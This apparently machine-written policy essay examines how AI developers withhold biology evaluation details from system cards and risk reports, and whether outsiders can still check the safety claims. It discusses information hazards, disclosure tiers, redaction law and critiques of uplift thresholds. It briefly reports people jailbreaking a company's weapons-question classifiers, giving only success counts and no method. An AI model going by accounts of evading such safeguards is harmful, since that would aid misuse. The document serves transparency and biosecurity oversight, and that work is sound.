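# Withholding biology details from AI system cards, and whether outsiders can still check the safety claims

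## Why biology results are treated as hazardous to publish

A system card is the report an AI company publishes with a new model, describing the tests the company ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. For the most capable models, the card normally covers whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the evidence for that answer. Companies withhold some of this evidence because publishing it could help an attacker, so outside readers can't see everything the safety conclusion is based on. Whether they should accept this depends partly on how dangerous the withheld material is, which varies greatly by type.

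### What a biological evaluation tests

The evidence comes from dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help with, something that could cause severe harm. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists three kinds used in biology. A benchmark scores the model's answers to a fixed set of questions. In a red-teaming exercise, experts act as attackers and probe the model at length. An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

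Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes an early exercise in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours with one of the company's models, through a secure interface without the public product's monitoring. Such work starts from threat models, which describe what information is dangerous, how someone would combine it to do harm, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be. Under this approach, a single alarming answer proves little, since an attacker would usually need many correct pieces in a row. The experts found that the model sometimes gave detailed, expert-level answers, though rarely in most of the areas they studied. Anthropic published these general findings but not the details, which it called "highly sensitive". Models have improved considerably since 2023, but companies still divide their reports in much the same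 way.

The results feed into a release decision. Many developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to such tests and typically set thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers novel ones. If a model clearly falls short of a threshold, the company can argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability. If the model reaches the threshold, or the company cannot rule that out, the company has to base its argument on safeguards such as trained refusals and classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. An outsider who wants to check a claim of inability needs to know whether the test was hard enough and how the testers handled elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts, attempts and computing budget they used to bring out the model's best performance.

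### Information hazards

The usual argument for withholding rests on the concept of an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard. A general approach can be an idea hazard even without such detail, because it may be all that a well-prepared person lacks. Even facts already in print can create an attention hazard, because an attacker faces a vast number of possible routes and experts who discuss the most potent ones shorten the search. Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable.

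In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) apply the concept of information hazards to biology and find no clear line between safe and dangerous knowledge. They consider how much a piece of information adds to what is already widely available. If a weapon requires several pieces of information, the hardest to discover is the most hazardous, and any one piece matters less while many others remain unknown. The hazard also depends on who is likely to read the information, because a few sophisticated attackers would probably rediscover an easy insight, while many unsophisticated ones might never get past it without help. When the degree of hazard is uncertain, they generally favour caution, because underestimating it is worse than overestimating it.

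Withholding biology results can also do harm. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise, and with the journal's consent they withheld its genetic sequence. This limited how many groups could work on a countermeasure and made it harder to learn that the danger was overstated. When other laboratories eventually received the organism, their results contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins.

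### Which parts of a report are hazardous

Test questions published with their answers carry the most risk. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, points out that a test of weapons knowledge may need detailed questions and answers on how to make weapons. Such an answer key may be more useful to an attacker than the model itself, because experts have already checked it. Questions without answers reveal less, but they still show which steps the experts consider difficult.

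Transcripts are almost as hazardous to publish as the answer key. A successful answer from the model contains much of the same information as the key, though without the guarantee that it is correct, and the transcript also includes the prompts that produced it. Transcripts in which the model fails or refuses are much less hazardous.

The threat pathway, meaning the agent and the route to harm that the testers had in mind, is mainly an idea and attention hazard. An attacker learns almost nothing from reading that a test concerned virology. But a full description of the pathway would show him which plan experts think is worth trying, even if it included no laboratory instructions.

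Naming the model that helps most and refuses least shows an attacker which one to use. The hazard lasts as long as the model is available and unfixed. A system card has to name its model, so the company can sensibly withhold only the particular weakness. The Frontier Model Forum favors identifying a model that is already public, even at some risk, because outside security experts can then help mitigate the problem.

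Scores are safer to publish because a percentage contains no biology. A high score might draw someone looking for help to the model, but a company that announces that its model has crossed a threshold has already revealed as much. Human baselines, the results of people who took the same test, are safer still, and the Forum thinks that publishing them would probably not add to the risk. Readers also need them to interpret a score. A result of 60 per cent is worrying if specialists manage 40, and much less so if students manage 80. A decision threshold, such as a rule that a certain result will trigger stronger safeguards, describes the company's conduct, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use it.

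A second reason for secrecy is to keep test questions out of the public text that developers use to train models. A model trained on the questions may score well on them, and the test then no longer predicts how it will handle new ones. Evaluators call this contamination. They can plant a canary string, a distinctive piece of text, in a published test to help detect later whether a model trained on it, but keeping public material out of training data is difficult. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada therefore proposes withholding some questions. It adds that only withholding a large share would reduce the problem substantially, because developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training. This reason applies to harmless questions as well as dangerous ones, but it doesn't justify withholding scores, baselines or thresholds.

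### Rules for deciding what to publish

The Frontier Model Forum sorts the contents of an evaluation into three tiers. The tiers reflect the preliminary thinking of its member firms, so the companies that write the reports also helped shape the tiers.

| Tier | Who may see it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific domain, general method, profile of participants, models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings, results on public benchmarks, limitations |
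| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Fully specified threat models, in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of results, techniques for enhancing the model's performance |
| 3. Private | Those responsible for safeguarding the model: the developer and, where appropriate, evaluators and government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets |

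Many of these placements depend on the results. The name of a tested model belongs in Tier 1 unless the evaluation exposed a serious weakness in it. A vulnerability can move out of Tier 3 once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. For benchmarks, the Forum asks for one public sample question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed.

The scheme mostly agrees with a ranking by hazard, but its treatment of elicitation is contentious. It places details of how testers enhanced the model in Tier 2, although many experts want them public, according to a footnote. The Forum suggests a compromise, such as publishing the hours testers spent or the general kind of tools they used. The scheme also withholds in-depth methods for uplift studies from the public, even though these studies most directly measure the main concern, which is how much a model helps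 people do dangerous biological work.

The brief also reports that some experts want more openness when a company claims its model lacks a dangerous capability, because there is less to hide and outsiders need to be able to review the claim. Once a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little beyond the overall risk level. The public would then get less detail about models assessed as more dangerous.

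The Forum's rules allow information to be shared more widely only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada instead recommends maximising transparency by default and making a deliberate decision about each exception. It says evaluators should at least state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. They should also nearly always give confidence intervals. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 per cent interval of 74 to 89, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. Where a dataset is too dangerous to release, the department wants evaluators to explain how they built and validated it, possibly with synthetic examples. The two documents agree about weapons recipes and jailbreaks, but differ over details that would help a reader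 judge the test and might conceivably help someone do harm.

A framework from the research organisation RAND tries to settle such cases by scoring them. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, have researchers fill in a short form when they propose a project and a longer one once it is under way, then repeat both before publication. The forms record benefits as well as risks. Researchers rate likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5, and a five-by-five grid turns the pair into one of four outcomes:

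- publish without restriction;
- publish without the hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive data;
- share the results only with selected people who need them;
- do not do the research.

In a worked example, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2, a fairly modest rating, are enough to take the methods out of a paper. Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid is crude where probabilities are small. It can put a 0.01 per cent chance in the same box as a 1 per cent chance, although for the same harm the expected damage differs a hundredfold. They treat the grid as one view of the risk and leave the decision to the organisation's leadership, with advice from an independent review body in hard cases.

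### The H5N1 papers

In late 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research open to misuse, reviewed two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. Two research teams had altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, a common animal model for human flu. According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the board had no legal power over publication but advised *Science* and *Nature* to publish the papers only after removing details that would enable direct misuse.

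In March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously for full publication of one revised paper and 12 to 6 for the other. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* gives some of the official reasons: the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and airborne between ferrets, and the data might help public health surveillance. Board member Ken Berns gives a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*: there was no good international mechanism for passing the removed details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job.

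American policy had no middle route either. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that under a 1985 presidential directive, fundamental research was either open or classified, and that classifying work from an unclassified laboratory was impractical. *Nature* published its paper in full that May, and the *Science* paper followed. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records that Michael Imperiale, who sat on the board, later told a workshop that publication is far too late to try to stop such information.

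### The DNA screening study

A more recent study set up the channel that the H5N1 board had lacked. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences. In 2023 Microsoft researchers found that AI design tools could produce altered versions of a toxin that the screening software largely missed, and they worked confidentially with the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience and others to fix the software. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Bruce Wittmann, one of the researchers, recalls that the companies patched the flaw within a week or two and that the team wrote the paper within a month. Deciding what the paper could contain took another year and a half to nearly two years. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work.

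Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a tiered-access solution in which a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the sensitive data and code. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and purpose, an expert committee reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. The rules allow material to be declassified once the risk subsides, and an endowment from the Microsoft team pays for the service.

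The team decided what to restrict by asking whether releasing each item would change the risk at all, compared with what a person could already do using open tools. Tessa Alexanian of the non-profit says on the podcast that this comparison let them publish more. The October 2025 version in *Science* contains a lot of information that the December 2024 preprint left out.

James Diggans of Twist explained to the National Academies workshop how review can remove more from a text than it should. The reviewers who read the draft before publication disagreed widely because their tolerance for risk varied. Those with the least tolerance tended to have outsized influence, because publications remove information until every reviewer is satisfied, which gives each one a veto. If each reviewer independently had a 90 per cent chance of clearing a harmless passage, it would survive five reviewers 59 per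 cent of the time and ten reviewers only 35 per cent. Evidence seldom settles the disagreement because, as Diggans noted, nobody can make the proteins in a laboratory to see whether they would work as weapons.

Twist Bioscience's workshop slides, *DNA synthesis screening*, propose a common scale for how hard information is to obtain. It runs from what a trivial web search would turn up, to what would take an hour to find, to what a reader could work out from three published papers, to what only deep experts know. A reviewer who wants a passage removed would have to say where it falls on the scale, and others could check that placement. The wording of the request to reviewers may also matter. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds AI models of proteins, told the same workshop that his firm had asked its reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, and that they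 had reached agreement fairly easily.

A company that lets every cautious reader remove a line from its system card should expect the same loss of detail. *Science* could reject a manuscript if its methods were too vague to reproduce, and that refusal led to the tiered release. But a company publishes its own system card, so no journal editor can send it back for more detail.

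## What companies leave out, and what the law lets them redact

A company can withhold evidence about biological risk in four ways. It can remove a passage and mark the gap, publish a summary in place of the data, leave something out without saying so, or publish no report at all. Laws and company policies on redaction mainly cover marked gaps, which readers can already see.

### Four ways of withholding

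The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a company-wide assessment of catastrophic risk, lists Appendix 7.7 in its table of contents only as "Appendix redacted". The heading gives no subject or reason for the redaction, but readers can see that the appendix exists and ask about it. Its position between an appendix on levels of protection and one on the security of model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model, suggests that the missing text concerns safeguards or security.

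Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives only the key features of the company's threat models, which Anthropic acknowledges is not a full explanation or defence of them. The report describes ASL-3, the stronger protections that the company applies to models that might give significant help with weapons. Anthropic designed these protections around the expectation that an attacker without expertise would need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months. It consulted outside experts, but readers can't examine the analysis behind that expectation.

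Unmarked omissions are harder to document, because an outsider has to infer that something is missing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1 includes experts' ratings of catastrophic scenarios they developed with the model, but it omits the scenarios and doesn't note the omission at that point. Few readers would want the scenarios published, but the treatment of uplift is more puzzling. Anthropic lists "uplift trials" among its methods, yet the section on tests with people contains only participants' and reviewers' judgements and a planning exercise in which every team used the model. The company may have run a comparison with a group that had no model and left it out, or it may use the term for the experts' ratings, but a reader can't tell from the card.

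Companies sometimes publish no report at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Models that a company uses only internally can also go unreported. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, requires a Risk Report to cover an internal model if the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. Greater ability in biology doesn't trigger this requirement. This exclusion is defensible while outsiders can't use the model, but the public may first learn of a jump in biological ability when the model goes on sale.

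### Anthropic's reasons for redacting

The 2025 safeguards report opens with a notice that the internal version has more detail on three kinds of sensitive content: proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that the company was still refining. The reason for withholding the first is commercial and the reason for the second is safety, but neither reason covers preliminary analyses. An unfinished study can mislead readers, but it can also contain the first sign that a safeguard is weaker than the company thought.

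The public version still has useful numbers. Anthropic publicly challenged people to get past an earlier version of its classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight, and each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours. From these figures, readers can see roughly how hard the task was without learning how anyone did it. Anthropic also warns that the classifiers in its products are smaller and may be less robust.

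Later reports gave two reasons. In a single notice covering all the redactions in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic said the missing text would either directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic used nearly the same notice in a later report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, but dropped the word "directly" and added proprietary information to the commercial reason. Both changes make the wording slightly broader, though they may not have affected what the company removed.

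When the same notice covers both safety and commercial redactions, readers can't tell why a particular passage was removed. A missing paragraph about a classifier might have helped someone evade it, helped a competitor copy it, or both. Readers who would accept withholding information from a weapon-maker may be less willing to accept withholding it to protect a product. Anthropic promised to ask reviewers inside and outside the company whether the redactions were appropriate.

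Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes changes to the redaction rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy (section 1.3.4). The current version of the policy, which took effect on July 8, requires Anthropic to disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version of a Risk Report. Anthropic also aims to briefly justify each redaction, though it warns that the justification will often be very general. The company considers that its previous Risk Report already met the disclosure standard, so the new rule put an existing practice in writing.

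The policy lists four grounds for redaction: legal obligations, including contracts; intellectual property, including confidential business information; public safety; and personal privacy. The list is open-ended, since the company's reasons "include but are not limited to" these. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to match each redaction to one of the four. In a brief justification, Anthropic could cite public safety or say only that the passage was sensitive.

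The July revision also reduced the number of employees entitled to the full text. Anthropic had promised it to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises it to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest. Anthropic explains that some information may be material to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share across a growing company. Evidence behind a safety conclusion can therefore be missing from both the public version and the one most employees read.

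Some problems are missing from reports because the company doesn't know about them, so an unredacted report would omit them too. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". By September, it described the risk as low but still not negligible. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a personal blog, connects the change to an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers that Anthropic had not noticed earlier.

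### Biology in two system cards

Anthropic published the Mythos 5.1 system card on September 1, 2026. Vetted users get the model with looser safeguards, while the general public gets it with more protections as Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations itself, but outside organisations, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, supplied or took part in several of the biology tests.

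| Test | Published result | Point of comparison | Not in the card's account of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red teaming in biology | Median uplift rating of 2 out of 4 | Full scoring rubric; ratings of the earlier Mythos 5 | Scenarios, transcripts |
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Company threshold of 0.80 | Task materials, human scores |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | Expert average of 0.221 | Sample questions |
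| Designing DNA that evades screening | Met all five criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | "Low concern" level requires all 10 | Names of the pathogens |

Disclosure mostly follows the ranking by hazard, with scores and thresholds made public and the contents of the tests withheld. Anthropic gives no reason in the card for the gaps in its description of these tests, though readers can infer one for most of them. Human scores on the long virology tasks are the exception, because publishing them would reveal no biology. Without them, readers have to trust that 0.80 is a sensible threshold. Anthropic refers readers to its earlier cards for fuller descriptions of these automated tests.

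The card has much more detail about an exercise with a defensive purpose. Frontier Design Group, an outside partner, paired five biologists with experts in language models and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Anthropic names the organism and explains a technical trade-off that specialists noticed but the model did not flag. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of general biologists. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model, but their opinion is not a measurement of uplift. The card omits the teams' scores, although publishing them would be harmless.

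Exact scores can also help outsiders see the limits of a test. Anthropic recently updated the virology questions with images and judges the new version equivalent to the old. Mythos 5 scores 0.59 and Opus 5 scores 0.55 on the new version, but Opus 5 led by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old one. The company does not consider these differences meaningful, and all the scores are far above the expert average. The reversal shows that the test can't reliably rank models this close together. Outsiders could not have noticed this if the card had reported only that every model beat the experts.

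The card gives readers less evidence on CB-2. Anthropic's conclusion relies on the model's weaknesses, such as poor strategic judgement, a lack of original ideas and mistakes that take expertise to catch. Reviewers found errors of orders of magnitude and dose figures that proved to be guesses, but the card includes no examples or count of these failures. Even an edited excerpt from a failed answer could reveal which plan the experts were pursuing, but a count would not. The card does report two automated tests developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, one with a baseline of 57 human participants.

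Anthropic gives a different reason for writing less about thresholds that a model has already crossed. If it has put the necessary protections in place, it may spend less time discussing whether the model crosses the threshold, because the answer no longer changes what the company does. The Frontier Model Forum's case for saying less about such models is based on hazard instead.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. In its executive summary, the company again judges that the model has CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It reasons that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2. The summary contains no biology scores, and its argument depends on the earlier card, including anything that card leaves out. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names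 Frontier Design and the research organisation METR among the external evaluators.

System cards also go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) points out that they show how safeguards performed at launch but not what happens afterwards. The BioTIER test has 542 prompts, ranging from harmless biology to topics that SecureBio thinks companies should restrict. Between early October and early November 2026, most models' results hardly changed, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37 to 57 per cent. The company could not have included this change in the model's card, because it happened after the card was written.

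### What the law allows

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report with each new model. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can serve as the report. Smaller developers need only publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, so they may lawfully leave out biology. Large developers also send summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

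The Act's rules on redaction are stricter than Anthropic's own in some respects:

| | Anthropic's policy | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Risk Reports | Documents that a developer publishes to comply with the Act's transparency rules |
| Grounds | Legal and contractual obligations, intellectual property and confidential business information, public safety, privacy, and others | The developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, federal or state law |
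| Standard | The company aims to minimise redactions | The redaction must be necessary |
| Notice | Disclose each redaction and aim to justify it briefly | Describe its character and justification, as far as the reason for it permits |
| Full text | At least 200 employees receive it | The developer keeps it for five years |

California's Act allows redactions only on the grounds it lists. These don't include preliminary analyses (one of the categories in Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report), keeping test questions out of training data, or, by itself, a contract with an outside tester. The trade secret ground covers only the developer's own secrets, so a company redacting a partner's private test questions would need another ground, presumably public safety.

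These limits apply only to redactions, however. The Act requires no more than summaries and sets no minimum level of detail, so a company can leave out transcripts, test questions and even most of its scores by writing a short summary. Because it hasn't redacted anything, it doesn't have to describe or justify what it left out. The Act's main protection against selective summaries is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company ran five tests and reported only the reassuring one, its summary might well be misleading, but someone would have to find out about the other four tests before they could challenge it.

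New York's legislature paid more attention to what officials could see. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, let developers redact the safety protocols they published but gave the attorney general access on request to versions redacted only where federal law required it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

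Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice send the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each covered model. They publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Neither safety nor commercial sensitivity is a reason to send the AI Office only a summary.

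### Who can overrule a redaction

In California the company decides what to redact. The redaction clause doesn't require an official to approve the decision, give readers a right of appeal, or oblige the company to send anyone the full text. The Act creates civil penalties for violations, so the state could presumably challenge a redaction afterwards as unnecessary, and the five-year rule would preserve the evidence. But the state would need grounds to suspect a particular redaction, and the company's description of it may be short.

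Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report. Outside reviewers can object publicly to a redaction but can't restore the text. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that were missing from the public version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on terms that allowed Anthropic to veto or redact the review, though Anthropic removed nothing.

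Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so extensive that a public reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, decides whether the redactions are that extensive. If every model in the report is below the AI research threshold, removing biology evidence does not trigger a compulsory review, however much is removed, though the Trust can still request one.

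Unlike outside readers, the EU's AI Office routinely receives the full report. It can compare that report with any summary the company publishes and notice when the summary leaves out evidence that would change a reader's mind.

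## What outsiders can check from the public text

Most outsiders have only the published system card to go on. A typical card reports that a model scored below some level on a set of biology tests and concludes that the model lacks a dangerous ability. That conclusion depends on five separate claims, and an error in any of them undermines it.

| Claim | What a reader needs to check it | What could help an attacker |
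|---|---|---|
| The test measures the right skill | Outline of the threat model, sample tasks | Full threat pathway, unredacted tasks |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Model version, safeguards on or off, tools, attempts, computing budget | The prompts and techniques that worked best |
| The score is right | Number of tasks, grading method, agreement between graders, margin of error | Answer key or grading rubric |
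| The threshold is sensible | Human baseline, reasons for the cut-off, when the company set it | Detailed threat analysis |
| The conclusion follows | How the company weighed the results, what would have changed its mind | Very little |

Withholding details weakens the first claim most, because readers who can't see the tasks can't tell what skill they require. For example, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026) that finding errors planted in published laboratory protocols doesn't show that a model can help someone fix a failed experiment. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), an overview of a project on comparing biological evaluations, adds that a test may examine the underlying model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, or the effect of AI access on people's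 performance. A result about one of these may not support a claim about another.

Developers can avoid part of the hazard by testing models on harmless substitutes for dangerous organisms. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated laboratory exercise in which the model had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms. OpenAI can describe such a test openly, but readers have to judge whether the skill carries over to dangerous organisms. Anthropic had this difficulty with questions about engineering harmless organisms, which SecureBio designed to avoid information hazards. Anthropic could not say what score would be worrying, and treated the results only as weak evidence.

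### The Claude Opus 4 uplift trial

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 shows what readers can learn from partial information. It describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The average score with Opus 4 was 2.53 times the control group's.

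This ratio is hard to interpret without the absolute scores. It could describe a rise from 2 to 5 per cent, which would leave both groups far from a usable plan, or from 39 to 99 per cent, which would make the second group's plans almost complete. Anthropic did publish the scores: 25 per cent for the control group, 63 per cent with Opus 4 and 42 per cent with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. It also reported that all participants "hit critical failures", so even a fairly high score did not mean a plan would work.

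According to the card, Anthropic also considered a ratio of 2.8 or less acceptable, and thought that a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Ho and Berg (2025) noticed a problem with the ratio of 5 in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a review from the research organisation Epoch AI. The control score was 25 per cent, so a ratio of 5 would require a score of 125 per cent, and the card doesn't say whether scores can exceed 100. If they can't, the highest possible ratio in this trial was 4, and no model could have reached the threshold.

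The alternative measure doesn't solve this. Ho and Berg suggest that raw uplift may be the gain divided by the score with the model. On that definition, a ratio of 5 always gives a raw uplift of 0.8 (1 − 1/5), so the two thresholds are identical. If raw uplift is the difference between the scores, reaching 0.8 would have required a score of 105 per cent.

Although 2.53 was also below the lower threshold of 2.8, Anthropic judged it too close to rule out dangerous capability and applied its stronger ASL-3 protections. Both averages have a margin of plus or minus 13 points, which the card doesn't define in its account of the trial. If 13 points is the standard deviation among about nine people per group, a rough 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If it is a 95 per cent margin on each average, the interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.4. Both intervals include 2.8, so a reader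 can agree with Anthropic's decision without seeing the rubric.

Without the rubric, though, readers can't tell what a score of 63 per cent means. The plans may have been nearly workable, or most of their marks may have come from easy steps. Deloitte updated the rubric after an earlier round and used the new version to put the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at 1.53. Readers can't tell how much the update changed the scale.

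Anthropic has a strong reason to withhold the rubric, because it assesses the key steps in acquiring a weapon and could be used much like an answer key. That reason doesn't apply to the maximum score, the number of items, the agreement between graders, or whether the graders knew which group had written each plan. The card names the firms that supplied the participants, but its account of the trial doesn't describe the participants' expertise, although the Frontier Model Forum puts that information in its public tier.

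The origin of the 2.8 and 5 is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic attributes the figures to its threat analysis, and says elsewhere in the card that its best estimates of real-world uplift rely on a probabilistic model. Publishing the full inputs might reveal which steps experts consider most difficult, but a general description of the method probably wouldn't. Anthropic says it withholds some sensitive thresholds and results but shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners.

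A planning exercise also leaves out the practical difficulty of laboratory work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls such exercises imperfect proxies and describes a 2024 pilot that tested eight participants on basic protocols in a real laboratory. The pilot found no evidence of uplift, but the internet-only group did surprisingly well, which left little room for the model to help.

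Few other companies published anything comparable for critics to examine. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven AI companies, lists a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. Ho and Berg could find the oddity in Anthropic's threshold because Anthropic had published the threshold and a control score. A company that publishes neither avoids this kind of criticism, so critics who judge companies only by their visible flaws will discourage disclosure.

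### Whether the results support the conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in 2025 that companies mostly failed to explain why their results indicated safety. OpenAI said its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or substantially beat experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI did not explain why it thought the model could not yet give novices meaningful help, or what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance.

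Anthropic stated more of its thresholds, but Stein-Perlman called two of them "absurd", the ones for the uplift trial and for a set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic would have been concerned if a model matched or beat experts on at least 27 of the questions. Opus 4 beat them on 17, which Anthropic described as well below the threshold. Readers can debate this threshold only because Anthropic published it. A threat model in which every step has to succeed might justify such a high bar, but a novice with a model that outperforms experts on half the relevant questions could also be worrying.

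Stein-Perlman also suspected that companies were underestimating their models through weak elicitation. In his clearest example, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. Companies can reasonably withhold the prompts that get the most out of a model, since those prompts might help an attacker or a competitor. The number of attempts is much less sensitive, and in this case changing it raised the score almost fivefold.

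Within months the companies' main argument changed. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were now saying their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities. Their safety case therefore depended on blocking misuse and preventing theft of the models. He thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their safeguards against misuse were robust, though not a complete case. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining them.

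This change makes outside checking harder. A model's failed biology test gives an attacker little, but a detailed account of how a safeguard failed may show him how to defeat it. There is also no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI. Claims of inability still matter because Anthropic relies on one when it says a model has not reached CB-2.

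The policies behind the thresholds are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8, and the median was 18. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 51 per cent.

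Stelling and colleagues found independent oversight largely absent, with seven companies scoring zero on internal audit. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it hard for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept a commitment. Some commitments had also weakened between versions, and without a log of changes and reasons, readers could not easily tell whether the changes were justified.

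Neither Stein-Perlman's two posts nor SaferAI's main findings discuss redacting hazardous information. Their complaints mostly concern reasoning and commitments, which companies could set out without revealing dangerous biology. SaferAI scored what companies promised in their frameworks, so its percentages don't measure how much those companies disclosed in system cards.

### Whether outsiders can trust the scores

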